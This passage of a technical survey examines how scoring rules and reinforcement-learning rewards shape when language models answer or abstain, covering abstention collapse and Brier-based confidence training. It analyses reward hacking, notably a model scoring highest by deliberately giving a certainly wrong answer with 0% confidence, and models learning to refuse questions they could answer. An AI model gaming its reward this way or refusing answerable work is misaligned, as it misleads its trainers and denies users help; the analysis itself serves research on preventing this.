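The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12. Complete certainty in the right answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1, and certainty in "I don't know" scores 0. Burns rescored 12 existing tests this way for six fairly small models. On half of the tests, every model scored below zero. The highest score on any test was 0.19, from a model that had 68% accuracy on that test.

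The score distinguishes the two models as intended, but it isn't proper. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one of two answers. If it honestly reports 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 when it is right and −0.2 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.04. If it claims to be certain of the more likely answer, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, a model scores best by reporting complete certainty in the most likely answer if that answer is more than 50% likely, and complete certainty in "I don't know" if it is less. Training a model to maximise this score would therefore produce the same behaviour as a fixed threshold of 50%, and the model would stop reporting the graded probabilities that the score was meant to use.

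Burns says that his score, unlike proper scoring rules, is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. It may be useful for describing models that nobody has trained on it. But the Brier score is a better remedy for the first criticism, because it averages over all thresholds and still rewards an honest report.

### Forecasting systems and favourable questions

Even if a model answers every question, the people who publish its results can choose which results to report. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and answered questions from five forecasting platforms. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), they reported an average Brier loss of 0.179 for the system and 0.149 for the human crowd. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system's loss was 0.238 and the crowd's was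 0.240. The system also did better relative to the crowd on forecasts made early and on questions for which it found several relevant articles.

The paper openly gives both comparisons. Its filter was also fairer than picking cases after the event, because it used the crowd's forecast, which anyone could see before the outcome. A user could therefore have followed the rule "trust the system when the crowd is unsure".

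But the narrower comparison is much weaker evidence of skill. Someone who says 50% every time has a loss of 0.25. Over all the questions, the crowd beat that by 0.101 and the system by 0.071. On the uncertain questions, the crowd beat it by only 0.010 and the system by 0.012. The crowd knows little about these questions, so a forecaster who also knows little can match it. The system's lead of 0.002 could easily be luck.

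In more recent data, Dominus found that ForecastBench's entrants also did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. A developer who wanted to claim that a system rivals the market could therefore strengthen the claim by reporting only those questions. ForecastBench's minimum coverage requirement prevents this on its own leaderboard, but doesn't apply to results that a company publishes itself.

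A betting record covers only selected questions, because a system bets only where it disagrees with the price. Suppose one system makes 5 bets with an expected profit of 10 cents each. Another makes the same 5 bets, plus 45 more with an expected profit of 4 cents each. The second system's expected profit is $2.30 and the first's is only 50 cents, but the first has about twice the expected profit per bet. Total profit is the fairer comparison if both systems had access to the same markets and could stake the same amount on each bet.

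Trying many filters can also make a system appear to beat the crowd by chance, which is hard to detect from the published figures. If a system is exactly as good as the crowd, it has about an even chance of coming out ahead on any subset of questions. Someone who checks ten separate subsets then has about a 99.9% chance of finding at least one where it leads. A developer can rule this out by committing to a filter and then testing it on questions that haven't resolved yet.

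## Training language models with a reward for abstaining

Test scores influence a language model only through the people who decide which models to keep, whereas in reinforcement learning the score changes the model directly. The model responds to a question, a grader scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score includes a reward for abstaining, the model can in principle learn an answer threshold without being given one in its prompt. But some models trained this way decline almost every question, including those they can answer, a failure called abstention collapse.

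Most of this work uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each question and compares them with each other. Each response gets an advantage,

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

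### A reward with three values

The simplest reward is binary, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a ternary reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. (Zhepei Wei is not the Jason Wei of SimpleQA.) The ternary reward is the "right minus wrong" score applied to training, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

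Suppose a group of eight responses has two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the binary reward, the right answers have an advantage of +1.73, and the wrong answers and abstentions both have −0.58. Under the ternary reward, the right answers have +1.51, the abstentions +0.30 and the wrong answers −0.90. Only the ternary reward trains the model to abstain rather than give a wrong answer.

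Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it could read the documents:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The ternary reward halved the errors but also reduced right answers by about four per hundred questions. On a subset so hard that almost no method produced a right answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly every question wrong.

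Training with the ternary reward also caused little needless abstention on a separate test of school mathematics. The trained model declined under 3% of the problems and solved 85%, while the untrained Llama solved 83%. R-Tuning, an older method, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in repeated attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama declined 91% of the same mathematics problems.

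Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The formula for the answer threshold gives 25% and 75% for these rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

They concluded that zero is the best payoff for abstaining, but they judged all three models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the reward the middle model had trained on. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model in the last row scores 51.6 and the middle one 49.2. The better conclusion is that the training reward should match what an abstention is worth to the user, though the match needn't be perfect. If an abstention is worth minus half a point, the middle model still beats the one trained with that payoff,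 by 25.2 to 23.1.

The changes between rows are roughly what a threshold would produce. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per hundred questions. About 63% of the removed answers would have been right, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%. This is only a rough check, because the rows come from separate training runs.

### How far the payoff controls the model

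Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the payoff for abstaining on four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, with groups of eight responses. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages right, abstained and wrong.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
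|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The first row is what one would expect of a rational test taker, who never gains by abstaining when the threshold equals the chance that a blind guess is right. From there, Qwen abstains gradually more often, while Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% in a single step and then rises to 100%.

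Granite earns 0.30 points per question by always abstaining, which is more than it would earn by answering everything. The Granite model from the row above would have earned about 0.32 under the same payoffs. The difference is far too small to be reliable on a test of about a hundred questions, but it shows that always abstaining need not be the best policy for a model that ends up doing so. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all advantages are zero and the model can't learn to answer again.

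The model's behavior before this training matters as much as the payoff. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the untrained Granite output "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases. After training with a payoff of −0.25, the rate was 0%, because the groups almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. The model also got 66% of the problems right.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned another copy to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, and applied the same payoff of −0.25. That copy abstained on 81% of the problems and solved 9%. With a payoff of 0, it abstained on 96% and solved 2%. The model it started from must have been able to solve most of the problems it declined. A payoff determines the confidence threshold below which someone maximising her expected score would abstain, but it doesn't determine how often a model will abstain after training.

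### Three rewards on the same questions

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the binary and ternary rewards with their own method, also called KARL, which adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions from memory, using NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
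|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

The ternary reward produced the fewest errors, but the model trained with it also lost right answers that it had given before training. KARL's model answered 13 more questions per hundred than the ternary model and got about 60% of those right. The model trained with the binary reward answered another 41 per hundred, but got only a third of those right. Under the ternary reward, a question is worth answering if the chance of being right is above 50%. By that standard the ternary model was too cautious, because it skipped the 13 questions that were worth answering as well as the 41 that weren't.

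KARL has the best result in this table if the harm from a wrong answer is about 0.5 to 1.5 times the benefit from a right one. The binary reward is better below that range, and the ternary reward is better above it.

The comparison differs for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. After training with the ternary reward, it got 11.9% of questions right, abstained on 83.0% and got 5.1% wrong. With KARL, it got 26.3% right, abstained on 49.5% and got 24.2% wrong. KARL scores far higher on Gao and colleagues' reliability score, which favours models that answer about half the questions, but the ternary reward scores higher on right minus wrong, at 6.8 to KARL's 2.1.

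The original TruthRL experiments on NaturalQuestions showed no such loss of accuracy. With the ternary reward, Llama's share of right answers barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%, while its errors fell from 49.2% to 30.9%. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and used NaturalQuestions only as a test, whereas Gao and colleagues trained on NaturalQuestions itself. Gao and colleagues' ternary model also abstained twice as often.

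### Why groups of errors and abstentions favour silence

To explain the excess caution, Gao and colleagues examined the groups of sampled responses. Early in training, most of the groups that could provide a training signal about abstaining contained only errors and abstentions. Abstentions in such a group always have a positive advantage.

Suppose a group of eight has six errors and two abstentions. If the payoff is −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error has −0.58. If the designer lowers the payoff for abstaining to −0.9, the advantages stay the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap between rewards when a group contains only two different ones. A lower payoff can therefore weaken the push towards abstaining only in groups that also contain right answers.

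On hard questions there are few such groups. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly, and one response in a group of eight is an abstention, there is a 48% chance that the other seven are all wrong. Even one or two right answers may not discourage abstaining under the ternary reward, because abstentions have a positive advantage whenever errors outnumber right answers, as in the earlier example with two right and four wrong.

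Under the ternary reward, the model should abstain on such questions, but training it to do so does harm because the same network handles every question. Learning to say "I don't know" to hard questions can make that reply more likely on easy ones too. When Gao and colleagues trained with the ternary reward in batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also fell early in training, but less severely.

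### How the pull towards the original model disappears

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model may not prevent this, even though the original answered nearly everything. They also explain why.

They treat each response as a choice to answer, with probability P, or to abstain. Training adjusts the log odds of answering, v = ln(P/(1 − P)). The original model had log odds v₀. As in an exam with a penalty of λ for an error, an answer with a chance q of being right has an expected payoff of m = q − λ(1 − q). Abstaining pays 0, so the expected reward is P × m. A small change in v changes P by P(1 − P) times as much, so the push from the reward is

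P(1 − P) × m.

For a choice between two actions, the divergence from the original model has a similarly simple slope. If β is the strength of the penalty, the pull back towards the original is

P(1 − P) × β(v₀ − v).

Both forces contain the factor P(1 − P), which goes to zero as the model stops answering.

Suppose the original model answers 99% of the time, so v₀ is 4.6, and β is 0.01. When the trained model answers half the time, the penalty's pull back toward the original is 0.25 × 0.01 × 4.6, or 0.0115. When it answers one time in a thousand, it is much further from the original, but the pull is only 0.000115, a hundred times weaker.

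The penalty is also too small to deter the model from abstaining on every question. A model that never answers incurs a penalty of at most β × ln(1/(1 − P₀)), where P₀ is the original model's probability of answering. In this example that is 0.046 points per question. A reversed penalty, with the two models swapped in the formula, would grow without limit as P approached zero, but developers don't normally use it.

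### What else a collapse needs

Two vanishing forces don't cause a collapse by themselves. If the model could set v separately for each question, it would eventually answer every question clearly worth answering, however slowly. Che and colleagues show that, in the kind of model they analyse, a collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, through an internal signal of confidence that can vary only within limits.
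- The model itself chooses whether to abstain during training.

For example, take ten questions and a penalty of 4.5 for an error, which gives a threshold of 82%. The model has a 25% chance of being right on eight of them and a 95% chance on the other two. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the two easy ones, for an average total of 1.45 points. But if training mostly moves the probabilities of answering all ten questions together, the loss of 25 points on the hard questions outweighs the gain of 1.45 on the easy ones, and the model stops answering any of them.

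This looks like progress to someone watching the average reward. Answering every question earns an average of −2.36 points per question and answering none earns 0, so the reward rises as the model stops answering the easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that in this phase the average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer would have to look at coverage to see that the model was answering fewer questions.

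The model can escape if it learns to treat the easy questions differently, which requires making its decision whether to answer depend more strongly on its internal signal of confidence. But the parameters that control this dependence also learn only from the few answers the model still gives, so the time needed grows exponentially with how much stronger the dependence has to become.

### How group normalisation moves the threshold

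The calculation so far uses the plain reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, creates a separate problem when answers become rare. Suppose one response in a group of G is an answer with reward r and the others are abstentions with reward 0. The mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

+√(G − 1) if r is positive, and −√(G − 1) if r is negative.

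In a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the designer set the penalty at 1 or 9. The average advantage of answering is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), where q is the probability of being right and G is the group size, so it is positive when q is above one half. Even if the designer chose a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 82%, the model is trained as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%.

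The shift happens only when the model answers a question at a rate well below 1/G. At higher rates, even while answers are a small minority, groups usually contain several of them, and the size of the penalty still matters. On a question with a 70% chance of a right answer, training therefore makes the model answer less often while answers are fairly common and more often once they are very rare, so the answer rate settles on the order of 1/G. Developers choose the group size mainly to balance noise against computation, but here it also determines how often the model answers a question on which the rule calls for abstaining.

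The same calculation applies to a payoff for abstaining. In a group with a single answer, a payoff of 0.3 should give a threshold of 65%, but normalisation again makes it 50%.

Some training systems discard groups in which all the rewards are equal and sample new ones, which avoids spending steps on groups from which the model would learn nothing. If a model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions. But Che and colleagues prove that discarding these groups doesn't change the reward's average effect on the model per sampled response, so discarding them can't prevent a collapse.

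### A collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory in three training runs on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small language model. They mixed 80% hard trivia questions, which the model had a 15–35% chance of getting right, with 20% easy ones, which it had at least a 90% chance of getting right. The penalty for an error was 4.5. Every response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They didn't divide by the standard deviation when comparing responses, so that normalisation can't explain the result.

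On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly, and was right 94–97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to respond. Based on 256 forced answers to each question at each check, they could be confident that the model's chance of being right stayed above the threshold on 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run.

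They then repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the push from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the pull towards the original model was almost zero. In the comparison run they measured, the push from the reward was still large.

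A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, also collapsed but later recovered. This model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, by which point most developers would have stopped the run. The median climbed back to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions.

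The experiment shows that the mechanism works in real language models, but the researchers chose the questions and the penalty so that answering everything would lose heavily. They tested one family of models on short trivia questions and forced the choice at the first word. The experiment doesn't cover the usual case, in which models reason first and then refuse in their own words.

### Why TruthRL's models didn't collapse

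Che and colleagues offer several reasons why the ternary reward worked in TruthRL. Its penalty of 1 already gives a threshold of 50%, so normalisation doesn't distort it. Answering every question may also have earned a positive average reward on TruthRL's training questions, especially with retrieved documents. If it didn't, a collapse would also produce a rising reward in a short training run.

The second reason fits the results with documents, where the model trained with the binary reward got 60% right and 40% wrong, so answering everything gained points. Without documents, the same training gave 43% right and 57% wrong, so answering everything lost points, at least on the test questions. Yet the model trained with the ternary reward didn't collapse without documents. It got 39% right and 16% wrong, and abstained on 45%. The remaining condition probably explains why. A full-sized model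 that reasons before it refuses may be able to separate easy questions from hard ones more quickly than the theory allows, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Che and colleagues also apply their theory to the first results of AA-Omniscience, in which almost every model scored below zero. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold, a negative score implies that training with the ternary reward would at first make it abstain more often. The leading models now score around 50, so this argument no longer applies to them, although a positive score doesn't rule out the same effect.

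### Making the payoff depend on difficulty

KARL counts a question as solvable if at least one response in the group is right. On a solvable question, a right answer earns +1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If no response is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. The rule needs no separate estimate of what the model knows, and it adapts as the model learns.

Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with a fixed estimate. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training and rewarded abstaining if all were wrong. Adding this to the ternary reward lowered right minus wrong on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect the estimate became outdated as the model changed.

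What answer threshold does KARL's rule imply? Suppose that in a group of G responses all the others are answers, each with an independent chance q of being right. If the last response is an answer, its expected reward is 2q − 1. If it is an abstention, it earns +1 only when all the others are wrong, so its expected reward is 2(1 − q)^(G−1) − 1. Answering therefore pays when

q > (1 − q)^(G−1).

| Group size | Threshold when all the others answer |
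|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 13% |

With groups of eight, the rule encourages the model to answer even when it has only a 25% chance of being right. Larger groups lower the threshold further because they are more likely to contain a lucky guess, and one is enough to make a question count as solvable. Users did not ask for a threshold of 20%, and a developer who doubles the group size to reduce noise unintentionally lowers the threshold.

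These figures are for the rewards before normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the threshold for a group of eight slightly, to about 22%. The threshold also depends on how often the model already answers, and is lowest when it guesses most. If the model abstains in seven responses and answers in one, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one has −2.65, so the threshold is back at 50%.

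KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups of errors and abstentions on those questions teach the model nothing. The other half use KARL's own reward, which keeps some abstentions in the mix. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. Gao and colleagues varied the first stage and also tried leaving out the second:

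| Version of KARL, Llama on NaturalQuestions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage entirely KARL's reward | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| First stage half binary | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| First stage entirely binary | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |
| First stage half binary, no second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |

The results in the first row are almost the same as those for the ternary reward, so the gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from the mixed first stage and not from the new reward alone. In the third row, the model had stopped abstaining by the end of the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues met the same obstacle on mathematics problems.

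The collapse theory may explain why the first stage helps. Before training, Llama was right on about 41% of the questions it attempted, so answering everything lost points under the ternary reward. Training with the binary reward raised this to 56%, so answering everything gained points and one of the conditions for a collapse no longer held. Qwen2.5 7B reached only 37% with the binary reward. That may be why KARL did worse than the ternary reward on right minus wrong for that model, although two models are too few to tell.

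### Adjusting the advantage instead of the reward

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward and adjusts only the advantage of abstentions. It estimates the model's chance of being right, p̂, as the share of right answers among the group's attempts, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention.

In a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the abstentions start with an advantage of +0.71. Here p̂ is one sixth, so the adjustment adds 0.67 and raises the advantage to +1.37. With five right answers and one wrong one, the advantage would go from −0.71 to −1.37. The adjustment changes sign when p̂ is one half, which is already the threshold for abstaining, so it increases the size of the advantage without moving the threshold.

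Putting the same amount, 0.67, into the reward for an abstention would also raise the first group's mean and lower the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, in a group where right answers are rare and the model most needs to learn from them. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ternary reward.

But the adjustment also strengthens the push that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. In a group of six errors and two abstentions, p̂ is zero, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. Pan and colleagues report no collapse with their recommended setting, though they trained for only 20 steps. When they multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, both accuracy and the quality of abstentions fell sharply, though results were good with no adjustment and with the full one. They attribute this to instability at small settings,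 but it could also be chance, since they ran each setting only once.

The benefit is small at best. The adjusted model abstained more appropriately than a model trained with the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the adjusted model would do better on at least 17 about a third of the time. The test may also not suit the method, because it includes many questions that nobody could answer properly, such as those with a false premise or missing context, whereas the adjustment teaches a model about questions that have an answer but that it can't answer correctly.

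### Leaving the decision out of training

A developer can also apply a payoff for abstaining without training the model to abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network to estimate, from a model's internal activity, the chance that its reasoning will end in a right answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the system stops the model as soon as the estimate falls below t. The language model doesn't change, so it can't learn to abstain on every question, and the developer can choose a new t without retraining anything.

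On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3, a small model, was right 16% of the time. When the system stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. The system still lost more than half of the right answers, since 64% of a tenth of the attempts is 6.4 right answers per hundred, down from 16. How many right answers it keeps depends on how well the small network predicts success. Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation for training, in which the model always answers and states its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold afterwards.

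## Requiring a confidence report on every answer

A developer can also prevent the model from abstaining during training. The model answers every question and adds a confidence report, its stated probability that the answer is right. The developer grades this report with a strictly proper score and applies an answer threshold only when people use the model. With a threshold of 75%, a user sees the answer if the report is at least 75% and "I don't know" otherwise.

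The model answers every question in training, so it can't learn to abstain too often, and trainers don't need to fill in missing scores the way forecasting sites do. But unlike a forecaster on a public site, the model chooses its own answer and then predicts the chance that the answer is right.

### Wrong on purpose

Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the reward is one minus the Brier score. A model that honestly reports q as its confidence gets an average reward of 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right. The model could instead get a reward of exactly 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as Paris for the capital of Australia, and reporting 0% confidence.

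The report in this example is honest, so a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent the trick. A forecaster who wants a low average Brier loss has to look for events with a probability near 0 or 1, but a model that chooses its own answers can create such an event on any question.

Che and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for right answers removes the incentive. If a right answer earns an extra α points, an honest report earns an average of

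αq + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + (α − 1)q + q².

The bonus doesn't depend on c, so the honest report is still the best one for any given answer.

| Chance of being right, q | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Without a bonus for correct answers, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected score than any answer that isn't certain to be right. With a bonus of 2, the expected score always rises with the chance of being right. An answer with a 30% chance then scores 1.39 on average, compared with 1 for the deliberate error.

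Training changes a model in small steps, so the slope of the reward matters as well as its highest point. For a given report c, raising the chance of a right answer changes the expected reward at a rate of α − 1 + 2c. Without a bonus, this rate is positive when the report is above 50% and negative when it is below. A model that initially reports 80% confidence on every answer therefore earns more reward by getting more answers right. The incentive reverses only after training has lowered its reports on hard questions below 50%, so a developer might not notice the problem early.

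### How large the bonus has to be

An honest answer beats a deliberate error whenever the bonus α is greater than 1 − q. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct therefore needs a bonus above 0.7, and one with almost no chance needs a bonus of almost 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a bonus of exactly 1 and prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its chance honestly. Che and colleagues want a bonus above 1 to help a model that is always wrong and always reports 0%. With a bonus of 1, if that model happened to get an answer right, it would gain 1 point from the bonus and lose 1 on the Brier score. A wrong answer would earn the same total, so the reward would not reinforce the right one. The two results are compatible because training might not reach the best policy from a bad start.

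The general condition in the proof by Damani and colleagues is that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one, whatever confidence is reported. At a report of c, the Brier loss is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The first loss minus the second is 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 for a right answer is enough to meet the condition.

No fixed bonus is enough for the log score, because the corresponding difference, ln((1 − c)/c), grows without limit as c approaches zero. With a bonus of 2, a deliberate error still beats any answer with less than about a 31% chance of being right. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%. A developer who uses the log score therefore has to keep reported confidence from getting too close to 0.

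### Why the report can keep learning

In abstention collapse, the push towards answering vanishes as answers become rare. When answers are compulsory, the grader can score every response. The push on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the model's chance of being right, so it is large whenever c is far from q. If a model reports 1% on a question it has a 95% chance of getting right, the push is 1.88, close to the maximum of 2.

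This advantage depends on scoring the whole range of reports. Che and colleagues simulated a developer who cares only about the threshold and gives every report below it the same score. With a threshold of 75%, the learned confidence got stuck at 74.99%, because lowering it further did not change the reward.

The argument is also weaker if the model writes its confidence in words. The model may hardly ever write "95%", in which case training can't reinforce it. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm in practice because language models usually start out overconfident, but this overconfidence is an observation about current models, not part of the proof.

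### Che and colleagues' training runs

Che and colleagues tested the remedy on the same mix of hard and easy trivia questions that had caused a collapse under the penalty rule. They used a bonus of 2 and an answer threshold of 82%. Coverage in the table is the share of questions with reported confidence above the threshold, apparently counting only the easy questions.

| Run | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier loss |
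|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 8,000 steps, three runs | 0.47 → 0.78–0.81 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| 1.5B model, 3,000 steps with another optimiser, three runs | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.41 → 0.57 | about 0.27 throughout |
| 7B model, 8,000 steps, one run | 0.42 → 0.98 | 0.94 at the end | 0.05 at the end |

Coverage rose in every run, which is good evidence that compulsory answers prevent the collapse.

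The evidence that the model learned which of its answers were right is weaker. Reporting the 1.5B model's overall accuracy on every question would have given a Brier loss of 0.245 at the start, when accuracy was 43%, and 0.214 at the end, when it was 69%. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, the model did slightly worse than this baseline both times, and the 7B model did only slightly better than its own (0.052 against 0.055). Most of the fall in the loss would then come from better answers rather than better judgement about them. Che and colleagues claim only that the small model moved in the right direction.

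The rise in accuracy may not carry over to new questions. A model can't work out trivia by reasoning, so it may have learned the answers to the questions it trained on.

The model's output also included no confidence report. The researchers estimated its confidence with a probe, a simple formula trained on the model's internal state after it had processed the question. Such a probe estimates how often the model gets that question right, not whether a particular answer is right. All the runs used one family of models, Qwen2.5, and short questions that a program could grade.

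### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to reason about a question, answer it, write an analysis of what could be wrong, and then state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence.

They trained the model on 20,000 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, with a model trained on a binary reward for right answers, and with that binary-reward model plus a second 7B model trained only to judge its answers.

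| Training | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA Brier loss | HotPotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Bonus minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

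There is no sign of deliberate errors. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy between the binary reward and the new one could easily be due to chance on a test of 1,000 questions.

The binary model was wrong on 37% of the questions, so its loss of 0.37 is what it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. Always reporting 62% would have given the last model a loss of 0.235, so most of its improvement over the binary model came from no longer reporting certainty. Its actual loss was lower still, at 0.21, because it also tended to report higher confidence when its answers were right. On the other six tests, its reports were still off by 21 percentage points on average.

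On mathematics, the second model had a slightly lower Brier loss than the model trained with the new reward, 0.15 against 0.17. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis before applying the new reward, the loss fell to 0.14, but accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning.

They also tested how much of the improvement came from the written analysis. Telling the binary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotPotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the new reward to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement and the analysis for a smaller part.

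### Three ways to make a model follow a threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right is above whatever threshold the user sets. They call this behavioural calibration. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, on competition mathematics in three ways.

The most direct method was to state a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, but it failed. The model learned to abstain more, though about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. The researchers attribute this to noise from the constantly changing thresholds. GRPO, the training method, may also have contributed, because its normalisation can cancel out the size of the penalty.

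Their second method has the model state its confidence and applies the threshold afterwards. The model's reward is the threshold rule's reward averaged over every threshold. This again leads to the Brier score, since the average is 1 for a right answer minus the Brier loss, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. A designer who starts from thresholds therefore doesn't have to add the correctness bonus separately.

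The third method uses the critic, a second network that some training methods include to predict how well a response will score. The critic's prediction at the end of the response serves as the confidence.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. In the table, ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than random. The last column is the Brier loss each model would have had if it had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

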